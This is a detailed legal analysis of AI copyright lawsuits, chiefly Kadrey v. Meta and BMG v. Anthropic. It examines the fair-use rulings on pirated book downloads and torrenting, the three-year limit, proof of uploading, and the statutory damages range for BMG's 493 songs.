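Meta behaved much as Anthropic did. According to *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Chhabria, 2025), Meta first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. Some publishers never replied, and most did not own the rights Meta needed. In October 2022 Meta downloaded LibGen to test whether the books were useful for training. In spring 2023, after the question reached Mark Zuckerberg, it decided to train on them without licences. In 2024 it added Anna's Archive, a compilation of several pirate libraries. Its downloads contained at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

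The authors argued that copying from a pirated source can't be fair use. Chhabria thought this was circular, because a fair-use analysis is meant to determine whether the copying was unlawful. He agreed with Alsup that downloading a book is a different use from copying it during training. But he held that a judge must consider the download "in light of its ultimate, highly transformative purpose", and he cited Alsup's opinion as one he disagreed with. He concluded that the download was transformative because the training was.

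Chhabria relied partly on the Google Books case, in which a New York appeals court judged Google's scans by their purpose, which was to build a search tool. That precedent is less helpful than it looks, because Google borrowed its books from libraries. Chhabria also gave the example of a researcher who downloads pirated books to write an article about pirate libraries. He thought that would almost certainly be fair use, but admitted that Meta was better able than the researcher to get its books elsewhere.

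Piracy was still relevant to his analysis. It might show bad faith, although he doubted that bad faith should matter much, since a copier's morals don't affect whether the copy replaces the original. He was more concerned that Meta might have helped the pirate libraries, for example by bringing them advertising revenue, or helped other people get pirated books. Either would have counted against Meta, but the authors had no evidence of either.

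The judges disagree most sharply about lost sales. Alsup wrote that every pirated library copy displaced a purchase. Chhabria considered the loss of "isolated sales to AI developers" too minor to outweigh such a transformative purpose. Alsup's view seems stronger, because under Chhabria's view a company with a good enough purpose would never have to buy a book. Chhabria could answer that neither the training nor the download is fair use if the training harms the market for authors' work, but that protects only authors who can prove the harm.

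In June 2026 the authors asked Chhabria to let them appeal his ruling on the downloads without waiting for the rest of the case. They did not ask to appeal the ruling that they lacked evidence of dilution, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026). He refused on 8 July, but called the issue difficult and wrote that "Judge Alsup's opinion makes a good point", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026). He wants the Ninth Circuit to receive the issues from the various Meta cases in a "tidy package", according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

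Alsup had also refused an early appeal. Anthropic wanted the Ninth Circuit to decide whether its storage and use of pirated books could be fair use, according to Mondaq's *District Court Refuses to Certify Fair Use Decision for Early Appellate Review*. Alsup thought an appeal before trial would let Anthropic seek a "sweeping rule" on an incomplete record, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial* reports. The settlement then ended the case.

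### Why Meta won, and what Chhabria said about dilution

Chhabria found that three of the four fair-use factors favoured Meta. Only the nature of the works, mostly novels and memoirs, favoured the authors. He considered the effect on the market the most important factor and discussed three ways training might harm that market.

Meta's expert could not get any version of Llama to reproduce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books, even with prompts designed to extract the text. The plaintiffs said they had lost fees for licensing their books as training data, but Chhabria, like Alsup, held that authors have no right to such fees.

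Chhabria found the remaining theory, market dilution, much more convincing. A model trained on romance novels can help people produce endless new ones, which may take sales from the originals without copying a word. He called Alsup's comparison with teaching schoolchildren to write "inapt", because a schoolchild can't produce countless competing books in almost no time. He expected plaintiffs to win many such cases, and wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal "in many circumstances".

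The authors in *Kadrey* had barely mentioned dilution. They had not shown that Llama could write whole books or that such books competed with theirs. They also had not shown how many sales they lost or how much worse Llama would have been without copyrighted books. Meta had expert evidence that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on the authors' sales. Chhabria therefore ruled for Meta, but stressed that the authors had "made the wrong arguments". The case was not yet a class action, so the ruling binds only the thirteen authors who sued.

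Lyrics are so short that BMG needs much less output than a novelist would to show that Claude can replace the original, but dilution may be harder for BMG to prove. Chhabria thought that famous authors had less to fear from AI competitors than unknown ones, and BMG's examples include some very famous songs. Someone who wants "Sympathy for the Devil" is unlikely to accept a new lyric about the devil. BMG would have a better argument about its less familiar songs, particularly if film-makers or advertisers who once licensed them now use AI-written songs.

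### Uploading as a separate question

Neither side had asked Chhabria for summary judgment on whether Meta unlawfully distributed books while torrenting, and the evidence was incomplete. He also considered distribution a separate right that needs its own analysis. A Meta engineer had written a script to stop the software from sharing files after downloading them, but apparently not during the download. Meta replied that even if it had uploaded something, the authors had not shown that it was their books.

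In 2026, the authors added a second claim about uploading. They had already claimed that Meta itself distributed the books, and the new claim, for contributory infringement, is that Meta helped other BitTorrent users to infringe. Chhabria criticised the authors' lawyers for raising it so late, but "reluctantly" allowed it in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint* (2026). He thought Meta might have a defence to the distribution claim, based on how torrenting works, that would not apply to the new one. He didn't describe the defence, but one possibility is that Meta sent each user only fragments of a file.

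BMG's original complaint made no equivalent claim, because its allegations about other people's infringement concerned Claude's users. Such a claim has also been harder to win since 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled for the internet provider Cox and required proof that a defendant intended its service to be used for infringement. The legal news service MLex notes that the Cox case concerned torrenting by Cox's subscribers, whereas the authors suing Meta object to Meta's own torrenting.

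Meta's main defence is that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, because sharing is "an inherent characteristic" of BitTorrent. Meta also called torrents the only way to get Anna's Archive in bulk, according to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*, an article on the file-sharing news site TorrentFreak. Chhabria had already questioned this defence in a footnote to his 2025 opinion. He wrote that uploading might not need separate analysis if a downloader could not avoid it, but that it appeared avoidable because users can change the settings.

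Later evidence further weakens the defence for LibGen. PayAuthors' *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026) summarises testimony that James Beldock gave on Meta's behalf. He said that a Meta engineer downloaded about seven million LibGen files directly in 2023. He also said that the engineers running the torrenting scripts did not understand the upload settings, and that any distribution was unintentional.

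Nobody has established how much Meta uploaded. In a related New York case, Meta admitted that "some data was uploaded", according to PayAuthors' *Meta's answer in Hobbs v. Meta admits downloading LibGen by direct download* (2026). Beldock testified that Meta doesn't know the amount and that its expert will estimate it from logs and Amazon's cloud-computing bills. The bills might show how much data left Meta's servers but wouldn't show which books it came from.

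Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson, who handles evidence disputes in the Meta cases, ordered the company on 11 September 2026 to hand over records of the commands its engineers typed on the torrenting servers. The records may show the upload settings. In October he told Meta to name everyone who decided to download or torrent the libraries, and to explain how it acquired nine terabytes of pirated data that it later deleted, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026).

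BMG's weakest point about Books3 is whether Anthropic torrented it, and testimony from a former Meta researcher bears on that question. According to Van der Sar's *Ex-Meta Researcher Torrented Pirated Books Dataset*, rightsholders suing Meta say the researcher, Stephen Roller, admitted torrenting a dataset that included Books3 and knowingly distributing the collection. Meta disputes this account. If it is right, Books3 was available by torrent as well as by ordinary download, so it remains possible that Anthropic torrented it.

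Chhabria will hear arguments on 25 February 2027 about which issues he can decide without a trial. The first trial, in a suit by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, is due to begin on 3 May, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026). An appeal would follow the judgment, so the Ninth Circuit probably won't settle the question through the Meta cases before 2028.

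### Lee's ruling on torrented films

The judge in BMG's case has already ruled in one dispute about torrenting for AI. Two companies that own adult films accuse Meta of torrenting at least 2,396 of them between 2018 and 2025. Meta argued that the companies had to allege that it used the films to train particular models. Lee (2026) disagreed in *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*, because the companies were suing over the torrenting itself. Two earlier cases had required allegations about training, but the plaintiffs in those cases were suing over copies made during training.

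That helps BMG's torrenting claim, which should survive at this stage even if Anthropic never trained on any songbooks. But Lee did not consider fair use. For the purposes of its motion, Meta had not disputed that downloading and uploading the films was infringement. It argued instead that individual employees or visitors might have been responsible.

The film companies also have evidence that BMG lacks. Their BitTorrent monitoring software records the internet addresses of people sharing their films. They say the addresses they link to Meta went on sharing 1,335 films for at least three days after downloading them. BMG can't now monitor what happened on LibGen's torrents in 2021, so unless someone else kept such records, it will have to rely on Anthropic's.

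### One BMG song under both approaches

Suppose Anthropic torrented a LibGen songbook containing the full lyrics of "Grenade", one of the songs BMG believes it torrented. The table shows how each judge's reasoning would apply to three versions of what happened next.

| What Anthropic did | Alsup's reasoning | Chhabria's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the songbook | Training was fair, but keeping the pirated library copy was not | Download and training were both fair, unless the training seriously harmed the market |
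| Kept it but never used it | Not fair | Unclear |
| Uploaded it to other users | Probably not fair, though he never ruled on uploading | Probably not fair, though he has yet to rule |

If Anthropic used the pirated lyrics for training, BMG could lose on training under Alsup's approach and still recover money for the pirated library copy. Under Chhabria's approach, either both the training and the download would be fair use or neither would, though this is probable rather than certain. Neither is likely to be fair use if Claude gives users the words of "Grenade" or if AI-written lyrics take a significant part of the song's market. If BMG can't show such harm, it could lose on both. Chhabria's approach is therefore riskier for BMG, but it gives BMG a better chance of winning on training.

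This view is also awkward for Anthropic, which stated in the *Bartz* settlement that it had not trained any commercially released model on LibGen or PiLiMi. If training excuses a download, a company that did not train on the book has a weaker excuse. Anthropic could point to experiments or unreleased models. Chhabria accepted that Meta's first LibGen download, which the plaintiffs said Meta had used only to test the data, was "a reasonable first step towards training". Anthropic's records should show whether anyone put this songbook into a training set, even for an experiment.

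Alsup objected to keeping pirated books without using them for training, so his reasoning gives BMG its best case over any songbooks that Anthropic kept but never trained on. Chhabria's reasoning is harder to apply to them. He wrote that a company does not have to make the lowest possible number of copies, but he was discussing spare copies of databases that Meta had used for training, and a songbook that Anthropic never trained on is not a spare copy of anything it used. He also found no evidence that Meta had downloaded books for any purpose other than training.

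Anthropic could say that it took all of LibGen to train on the useful parts, which it couldn't identify in advance. That would explain the download fairly well, but not why Anthropic kept the songbook after deciding not to train on it. A judge would need to know what Anthropic's employees intended in 2021, whether they ever considered the songbook for training, and when they rejected it. Anthropic's internal descriptions of a "research library" favour BMG.

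Both judges' reasoning favours BMG on the files Anthropic uploaded to others, because the recipients presumably wanted to read the files or play music from them, and Anthropic's plans for training would not make the recipients' copies transformative. Anthropic's best hope is that Judge Lee accepts Meta's argument that uploading was an unavoidable part of a lawful download.

BMG would still have to prove that Anthropic uploaded the relevant part of this songbook. In August 2026, publishers suing Meta demanded that Anthropic give details of every BitTorrent program it had used since 2019, including how it configured them. They then offered to accept an explanation of how Anthropic got the books and whether it had tried to prevent uploading. Anthropic declined. Its lawyers said that BitTorrent programs differ in how well they can suppress uploading, which makes it harder for Anthropic to argue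 that uploading is unavoidable. Van der Sar does not report them saying what Anthropic's own program did. Hixson refused the publishers' request because Anthropic's settings would reveal little about Meta's. That reason would not apply to BMG, which is suing Anthropic.

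## Anthropic's answer to BMG and the defences still open

Anthropic's main response to BMG so far is a 16-page motion, filed on 13 October 2026, that attacks two parts of the case but not the torrenting claim. The hearing is on 24 February 2027. Anthropic still has several possible defences to the torrenting claim. The time limit could do BMG the most damage, because the downloads took place more than three years before it sued. But Anthropic would have to show that BMG should have discovered them at a time when few people had heard of Claude.

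### From the complaint to the amended complaint

The US District Court for the Northern District of California first gave the case to Alex Tse, a magistrate judge in San Francisco. BMG wanted Lee to hear it, and said in its complaint that it would ask the court to treat the case as related to *Concord I* and *Concord II* because separate judges might duplicate work or reach conflicting results. Lee had taken the case by 24 April 2026, when the court paused all three lawsuits. Under that order, Anthropic had until 17 August to answer BMG or ask for dismissal, and BMG had until 23 September to oppose. The October motion responds to an amended complaint, so the schedule must have changed. Plaintiffs often amend after reading a first motion to dismiss, but BMG may have had another reason.

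The amendment seems to have removed the third and fourth claims, in which BMG blamed Anthropic for infringement by Claude's users. A Supreme Court decision shortly after BMG sued would explain why.

### Cox v. Sony and infringement by users

In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, record companies sued Cox, an internet provider whose customers were torrenting music. They argued that Cox was liable because it kept serving customers it knew were infringing. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox in March 2026. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) explains that contributory infringement now requires intent, and that knowing about other people's infringement is not enough.

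BMG based much of its contributory infringement claim on allegations that Anthropic monitored users' prompts, saw people asking for lyrics, and knew that Claude was supplying them. Those allegations might have been enough a few months earlier. In October 2025, Lee let a similar claim in *Concord I* proceed because the publishers had plausibly alleged "the requisite knowledge", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025).

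BMG also alleged intent. It pointed out that Anthropic's contractors had asked Claude to rewrite an Eminem song in Beyoncé's style and a Beyoncé song in Eminem's, and that a co-founder had asked for Bob Dylan's lyrics. But a company that wanted its customers to infringe would be unlikely to install filters to stop them. BMG had cited those filters as proof that Anthropic knew about the problem, but proving knowledge is much less useful after *Cox*.

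The fourth claim, for vicarious infringement, doesn't depend on the defendant's knowledge or intent, so *Cox* didn't obviously rule it out. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music v. Anthropic I Second Amended Complaint* (2026) reports that the *Concord I* publishers gave up both kinds of claim anyway. In the April order, Lee noted that the vicarious claim in *Concord II* rested on "nearly verbatim allegations" and told the parties to discuss dropping it too. The same order covered BMG's case, so BMG's lawyers could see that their own vicarious claim was in doubt.

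None of this affects the torrenting claim, in which BMG accuses Anthropic of making and sending the copies itself.

### What the October motion attacks

First, Anthropic wants Lee to dismiss the part of the training claim that concerns lyrics written by Claude models released after October 2023, when the other publishers filed *Concord I*. According to PayAuthors, Anthropic argues that all six of BMG's examples come from an investigator's 2023 declaration, and that BMG itself says later models have stronger filters.

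This is a good argument, because six answers from 2023 are weak evidence about models with different filters, and BMG could have tested the newer models before it amended its complaint. BMG can reply that it believes the filters cover only the *Concord I* songs, and that only Anthropic has the records of Claude's answers to users. If Lee agrees with Anthropic, BMG can still sue over the answers of early models such as Claude 2, and over the training itself, which Anthropic doesn't challenge in this motion.

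The second target is the whole claim about copyright management information (CMI). The law forbids intentionally removing CMI, or distributing copies knowing that someone has removed it, if the person knows or has good reason to know that this will help or hide an infringement. Lawyers call this "double scienter" because the plaintiff must prove two kinds of knowledge. For example, someone who crops out a photographer's name to make a picture fit on a page has removed CMI, but may have had no idea that this would help anyone infringe.

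BMG alleges that Anthropic removed copyright management information by stripping titles and credits from lyrics while cleaning its training data, using datasets from which other people had already stripped them, and designing Claude to output lyrics without them.

Anthropic relies on *Doe v. GitHub*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on 16 September 2026. Programmers had sued over Copilot, an AI tool that suggests computer code, saying that it reproduced their published code but left out the credits and licence terms. The court upheld the dismissal of their CMI claims, treating a model's output as a new work from which nobody had removed anything. On this reasoning, Claude does not remove the songwriter's name when it writes out a lyric without it.

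That seems an odd way to describe a word-for-word copy of a song, and BMG may argue that the decision doesn't go so far. Its better argument is about the cleaning stage, when Anthropic ran software that could delete names and titles from a document that did contain them. Anthropic answers that BMG hasn't plausibly alleged that this happened to its own songs, or that Anthropic had the required knowledge. The second point looks difficult for BMG. Anthropic's engineers may have deleted footers simply because they were poor training text, and BMG's own quotation about "useless junk" fits that explanation.

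Lee let the *Concord I* publishers pursue a CMI claim in 2025, but that was before *Doe v. GitHub*. The November 2026 dismissals in *Concord II*, reported by Law360, give BMG reason to worry about both claims that Anthropic is challenging.

### How the motion treats torrenting

The motion asks Lee to dismiss Count I in part and Count III in full. Torrenting was the second claim in the original complaint and is presumably Count II now, which would mean Anthropic has not moved to dismiss it. PayAuthors reports that Anthropic did not move to dismiss the torrenting claim in *Concord II* either.

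BMG could lose one small part of its piracy case: the allegation, made under its copyright management information (CMI) claim, that Anthropic removed CMI "when it torrented" books. BitTorrent's fingerprint check rejects altered pieces, so torrenting a songbook copies the title page and credits along with everything else. If anyone removed them, it was either the person who made the pirated file or an Anthropic engineer who cleaned it later.

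Anthropic's silence about torrenting is weak evidence of how it will defend itself, because a defendant normally raises fair use and the time limit in its answer, the paragraph-by-paragraph response to the complaint. A motion against part of a complaint usually postpones the answer to all of it. The table shows what Anthropic has said about each defence so far.

| Defence to the torrenting claim | Status |
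|---|---|
| BMG sued too late | Possible, and not in the October motion |
| BMG can't prove that a song was in a downloaded file | Possible, and not in the October motion |
| BMG can't prove that Anthropic uploaded anything | Possible, and not in the October motion |
| BMG doesn't own the right it is suing over | Anthropic has told Lee that the publishers may have ownership disputes |
| Fair use | Raised for pirated books in *Bartz* and for training in *Concord I*, but not yet against this claim |

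### The three-year limit

A copyright owner has to sue within three years after a claim "accrues". If a claim accrues on the day of the copying, BMG sued too late over every download. Anthropic took the PiLiMi books in July 2022, so the deadline for suing over them would have been July 2025, eight months before BMG filed. For the LibGen books, which Anthropic downloaded in June 2021, BMG would have been about 21 months late. Even by BMG's own date of June 2022, it would have been nine months late.

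BMG therefore needs the discovery rule, under which the three years begin when the owner learns of the infringement or reasonably should have learned of it. The Ninth Circuit applies this rule to copyright. In *Starz v. MGM* (2022), it let the television company Starz sue over films that MGM had licensed to other services more than three years earlier, because Starz hadn't known about those licences.

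The Supreme Court addressed a related question in *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024). Sherman Nealy, who had co-founded a record company, spent years in prison while his former partner licensed its songs. In 2018 he sued over uses dating back ten years. Warner Chappell argued that even if the discovery rule made his lawsuit timely, he could recover damages only for the three years before he sued. The Court ruled 6–3 that an owner who sues in time can recover for older infringements too. If BMG's claim is timely, BMG can seek damages for all of the 2021 and 2022 downloads.

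But the majority in *Nealy* only assumed that the discovery rule applies to copyright, because Warner Chappell hadn't asked the Court to decide that. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the three dissenters, thought it almost certainly doesn't. Lee has to follow the Ninth Circuit, so BMG is fairly safe for now. It would be in much more trouble if the Supreme Court took up the question and agreed with Gorsuch. So would Warner Chappell, which tried to limit the rule's effects in *Nealy* but now needs the rule for its own suit against Anthropic over the same downloads.

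### When BMG should have known

BMG sued on 17 March 2026, so under the discovery rule its claim is late only if it knew or should have known about the torrenting before 17 March 2023. Anthropic released Claude to the public three days before that date.

Nearly all the events that might have alerted BMG came afterwards. *The Atlantic* reported on Books3 in August 2023, the other music publishers filed *Concord I* in October 2023, Proof News published its investigation in July 2024, and the authors filed *Bartz* in August 2024. BMG says that the torrenting was "revealed in 2025", when Alsup described it in *Bartz*. The *Concord* publishers, who had been suing Anthropic for almost two years by then, told the court the same, according to Bloomberg Government.

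Lee thought those publishers had not investigated the downloads diligently enough, but that shouldn't hurt BMG much. The criticism concerned what the publishers could have found out during a lawsuit that began in October 2023. Even if BMG should have discovered everything on the day the publishers sued, it would have had until October 2026 to file.

Anthropic's best evidence is probably a December 2021 research paper by Askell and colleagues, which described the training data as mostly Common Crawl text and "internet books". A suspicious publisher might have asked where those books came from. Anthropic can also quote BMG's own complaint, in which BMG calls the contents of The Pile and Common Crawl "publicly known". If Anthropic should have known that Books3 contained BMG's songs, BMG arguably should have known it too.

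This argument has limited force for Books3, because BMG could have known what was in the dataset without knowing that Anthropic had a copy. It is very weak for LibGen and PiLiMi, because neither collection was part of The Pile, and a reader could not tell from a phrase like "internet books" that a co-founder had torrented millions of them. A jury is unlikely to decide that a music publisher should have worked this out by March 2023.

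BMG has two other replies. Each act of infringement has its own three-year limit, so even without the discovery rule, BMG could sue over any new copy Anthropic made from the pirated files after 17 March 2023, for instance to build a training set. This argument wouldn't cover the downloads themselves, and it isn't clear that keeping an old file counts as a new act.

The second reply is that *Bartz* suspended BMG's time limit, as a class action does for members of the proposed class. BMG would be unwise to rely on this, because it would have to say that it belonged to a class of book owners, which would help Anthropic argue that the *Bartz* settlement released BMG's claims. The argument also wouldn't help with LibGen, because three years had already passed when the authors sued.

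### Proof that the song was in the file

If the claim is timely, BMG has to prove that Anthropic downloaded each song on its list, even if Anthropic concedes that it torrented seven million books.

BMG's reply will depend on discovery. BMG will presumably ask for the LibGen and PiLiMi text that Anthropic had to give the *Concord I* publishers, and search the text for BMG's lyrics. Anthropic would find it hard to argue that this is too much work, since it has already handed over the files.

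Anthropic may have a stronger defence for songs that appear only as quotations. If a search for "Sympathy for the Devil" finds two lines in a biography of Mick Jagger, Anthropic can argue that it copied a trivial part of the song, or that the biographer's quotation was lawful. BMG would be wise to drop such songs and keep those that a songbook prints in full.

### Proof of uploading

BMG has so far argued only from how BitTorrent normally works, and Anthropic could answer that this proves nothing about its own settings.

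Anthropic could also argue that a program that offered a songbook to other users did not distribute it if none of them downloaded it. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), a case about image search, the Ninth Circuit held that distribution requires actually sending out a copy.

BMG would reply that other users were very likely to download something from Anthropic during such enormous downloads. This is persuasive about the collection as a whole but much less so about one songbook, which nobody may have wanted while Anthropic was connected. BMG would need logs or settings, which may be gone after four or five years. BMG has to prove the uploads, so missing records would ordinarily hurt its case, unless it could show that Anthropic lost the records after it had a duty to keep them.

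If BMG fails on this point, it can still sue over the downloading.

### Ownership and registration

BMG says that it owns each listed song, or controls it as an exclusive licensee, "in whole or in part". The words "in part" could cause trouble for BMG, because pop songs often have several writers with different publishers.

In *Tresóna Multimedia v. Burbank High School* (2020), a company that licensed music to school choirs sued over four songs. The Ninth Circuit held that it couldn't sue over three of them because it had obtained its rights from only some of the co-owners. A co-owner can't grant exclusive rights without the others' consent, and a company without exclusive rights can't sue. BMG could have the same problem with any song for which it is only the licensee of one writer's share. If the writer transferred the share to BMG outright, BMG is a co-owner and can sue on its own. BMG's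 reply therefore depends on its contracts and may differ from song to song.

BMG has deals with sheet music companies. If it gave one of them the exclusive right to print a song, Anthropic could also argue that that company, rather than BMG, owns the right that the download infringed. BMG could answer that its royalties from the songbook make it a "beneficial" owner, and beneficial owners may sue. But if the songbook is on the Works List, that answer would strengthen Anthropic's argument that the *Bartz* settlement covers BMG.

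An owner of a US work has to register it before suing, and BMG says all the listed songs are registered. Anthropic can check this in public records, and will also look at the registration dates, because late registration can prevent an award of statutory damages.

### Fair use

Anthropic has already argued that keeping pirated books was fair use, and Alsup denied it summary judgment. BMG probably can't stop it from making the argument again. Courts sometimes prevent a party from rearguing an issue it has lost, but they generally require a final decision, and *Bartz* settled before there was one on the pirated copies. But Anthropic can't hold BMG to Alsup's ruling that training was fair, since BMG wasn't a party. Lee can therefore follow Alsup's approach, follow Chhabria's, or take a different one.

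BMG will stress that Anthropic could have bought the songbooks. Anthropic's defence in *Concord I*, which PayAuthors summarises, is about lyrics in ordinary web text, so Anthropic can't simply reuse it here. Anthropic will also have to explain why a co-founder chose to torrent LibGen.

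## What statutory damages on 493 works could amount to

If BMG proved infringement of all 493 songs, a jury could award between $369,750 and $73.95 million in statutory damages. Reports that the case could be worth billions are wrong. The total depends mostly on whether Anthropic infringed wilfully, but also on how many different songs BMG has listed, who else owns them and when they were registered.

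### How the range works

A copyright owner who wins can choose either actual damages and profits or statutory damages. Actual damages and profits cover what the owner lost and what the infringer earned, and the owner has to produce evidence of both. Statutory damages require no proof of loss. Under section 504(c) of the copyright statute, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2024), they ordinarily range from $750 to $30,000 per work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful, and the minimum drops to $200 if the infringer proves that it had no reason to think it was infringing.

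The award is whatever "the court considers just" within the statutory range, but in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* (1998) the Supreme Court held that either side can insist on a jury to set the amount. BMG has asked for a jury. Feltner owned television stations that kept broadcasting Columbia's programmes after losing the licence. A judge had awarded Columbia $20,000 for each of 440 infringements, or $8.8 million. After the Supreme Court's ruling, a jury awarded $72,000 for each, or $31.68 million.

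Congress gave juries no formula for setting statutory damages. A 1976 House committee report, reprinted with the statute in the U.S. Code, explains that evidence of the owner's losses and the infringer's profits can influence the figure. Juries also commonly consider how deliberate the copying was and how large an award would deter others.

### The sums for 493 songs

These are the totals if BMG wins on every song and the jury awards the same amount for each:

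| Basis | Per song | 493 songs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for innocent infringement | $200 | $98,600 |
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $369,750 |
| Rate in the authors' settlement | About $3,000 | About $1.48 million |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $14.79 million |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $73.95 million |

The minimum for innocent infringement is hardly relevant to the pirated books, because Alsup wrote that Anthropic knew the collections were pirated. The settlement rate is rounded from $3,109 per work, which would bring BMG $1.53 million for the 493 works.

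The maximum of $73.95 million would not threaten Anthropic's survival. BMG notes in its complaint that Anthropic reported revenue at a rate of $14 billion a year in February 2026, so the maximum was about two days' revenue even then.

BMG also wants damages for the removal of copyright management information (CMI), which the law sets at $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. One violation for each of 493 songs would come to between $1.23 million and $12.33 million. A jury can add this to the damages for infringement. In a New York case over photographs of the 2010 Haiti earthquake, the jury awarded a photographer $1.2 million for infringement and another $20,000 for CMI violations.

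Adding both maximums for BMG gives $86.3 million, which is too high because the CMI claim covers only the songs in Exhibit A. BMG may also never get to argue the CMI claim because, according to PayAuthors, Anthropic has asked Lee to dismiss all of it.

### Why the case is not worth billions

AI Law Wiki's *BMG Rights Management Sues Anthropic Over Use of 493 Copyrighted Song Lyrics* (2026) puts the potential damages at "billions for 493 works", as does the site's main entry on the case, *BMG Rights Management v Anthropic PBC*. To reach $1 billion, a jury would have to award over $2 million per song, more than 13 times the legal maximum of $150,000. At that maximum, BMG would need to win on 6,667 songs to reach $1 billion.

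The mistake may come from confusing BMG's case with *Concord II*, which covers more than 20,000 songs. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell could also seek billions, because they say their suit covers at least "thousands if not tens of thousands" of works (Hong, 2026, *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft*).

BMG could in theory turn this into a billion-dollar case. It calls its lists "non-exhaustive", and it would need less than 0.2% of its nearly four million songs to reach 6,667. Damages on the whole catalogue would come to $3 billion even at the ordinary minimum. But BMG would have to amend its complaint again, add thousands of songs in time, and prove ownership, registration and copying for each. Lee has already asked in *Concord II* whether a sample of songs would do, so she may not welcome another very long list.

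The CMI claim is the only other way damages could reach $1 billion, because the law caps the amount per violation but not the number of violations per song. BMG could argue that Anthropic committed a new violation each time it cleaned the same lyrics for a new model. Ten violations per song at the maximum rate would come to $123 million. Reaching $1 billion would take 40,000 violations, or about 81 per song. That seems very unlikely, especially since Lee may dismiss the claim entirely.

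### One award per song

BMG asks for up to $150,000 per work "as part of each distinct infringing activity". On that reading, BMG could collect separate awards for downloading a song, uploading it, storing it, training on it and letting Claude repeat it. Five awards at the maximum for all 493 songs would total $369.75 million.

The statute provides one award per work "for all infringements involved in the action". The House report says more explicitly that an infringer owes a single amount "no matter how many acts of infringement are involved in the action". The U.S. Code reprints that explanation with the old range of $250 to $10,000. Congress has since changed the amounts but not the rule of one award per work.

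BMG's repeated statements that each kind of copying is a separate infringement therefore do little to increase its damages. They matter more to liability. For instance, if Lee finds that training was fair use, BMG can still recover for a download of the same song. A jury might also choose a higher figure within the range if it finds several kinds of infringement.

*Statutory Damages*, a chapter in a law book, explains that a copyright owner can get more than one award for a work by suing separate infringers who are not jointly liable. In Feltner's case, two stations' broadcasts of the same episode counted as two infringements. BMG has sued only Anthropic, and it appears to have dropped the claims that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by Claude's users. Those claims were its best chance of arguing that there were many infringers.

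The rule also means that the maximums for the training claim and the torrenting claim can't be added together. If a song is in both exhibits, BMG can receive only one award for it, even if it wins on both claims. If 493 is the number of entries in the lists and 100 songs appear twice, there are 393 different songs, and the maximum falls to $58.95 million.

### Whether a songbook counts as one work

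Suppose Anthropic torrented one songbook containing forty BMG songs. A separate award for each song would bring the total to between $30,000 and $1.2 million, or as much as $6 million if the infringement was wilful. A single award for the whole songbook would be between $750 and $30,000, or up to $150,000 if wilful.

Anthropic could argue for only one award per songbook. Under the statute, "all the parts of a compilation" count as one work when a court calculates statutory damages, and a songbook is a compilation. The House report adds that several copyrights, owners or registrations in one work do not multiply the awards. If a songbook counted as one work, BMG might have to share the award with other publishers whose songs were in the book.

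The Ninth Circuit, however, considers whether each part has independent economic value. In the 1997 appeal in Feltner's case, it treated each episode of a television series as a separate work, although Columbia had sold the series as a whole. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2023), a dispute over photographs of houses on a property website, it allowed a separate award for each of 2,700 images because each had value of its own, although VHT had registered its photographs together as a database.

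Songs pass this test easily, because people stream them and film-makers license them one at a time, and shops sell sheet music for single songs. Lee has to follow the Ninth Circuit, so forty songs in one book should count as forty works. Something like a short interlude that nobody licenses separately could fail the test, but BMG is unlikely to have listed many of those.

The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, considers how the copyright owner issued the works. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), the owners had issued their songs as two albums, so they received one award per album, even though a distributor had later sold the songs individually. The court declined to adopt the independent-value test, noting that the statute has no exception for valuable parts of a compilation.

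That is a fair reading of the words, but it might not reduce BMG's forty awards by much, even if the case were in New York. In *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes* (2016), the Second Circuit allowed separate awards for songs that record companies had also sold individually. BMG could argue that "Grenade" qualifies too, because it was a hit single long before Anthropic's downloads.

Anthropic could answer that the sheet music company published the songs together, with BMG's permission, and that Anthropic copied that book. In *WB Music v. RTV* (2006), the Second Circuit counted thirteen songs on seven CDs as thirteen works because there was no evidence that the owners had authorised any compilation. BMG presumably did authorise the songbooks. But *MP3tunes* suggests that songs first released separately still count as separate works after they appear in an authorised compilation, so Anthropic's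 argument would be credible in New York but would probably fail.

### Late registration and shared ownership

BMG can lose statutory damages on a song even if Anthropic infringed it. Section 412 of the copyright statute generally bars these damages for a published work if the infringement began before the work was registered, unless the owner registered it within three months of publication. Klemchuk's *What are Different Types of Copyright Infringement Damages?*, a law firm's guide, describes the same limit on lawyers' fees.

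"Rain on Me", for example, came out in May 2020. If Anthropic first copied it in a LibGen songbook in June 2021, BMG can seek statutory damages only if the song was registered by then. If it was registered in 2022, BMG couldn't rely on a copy Anthropic made in 2023 instead, because in *Derek Andrew v. Poof Apparel* (2008) the Ninth Circuit held that later infringements of the same kind are part of the one that began before registration.

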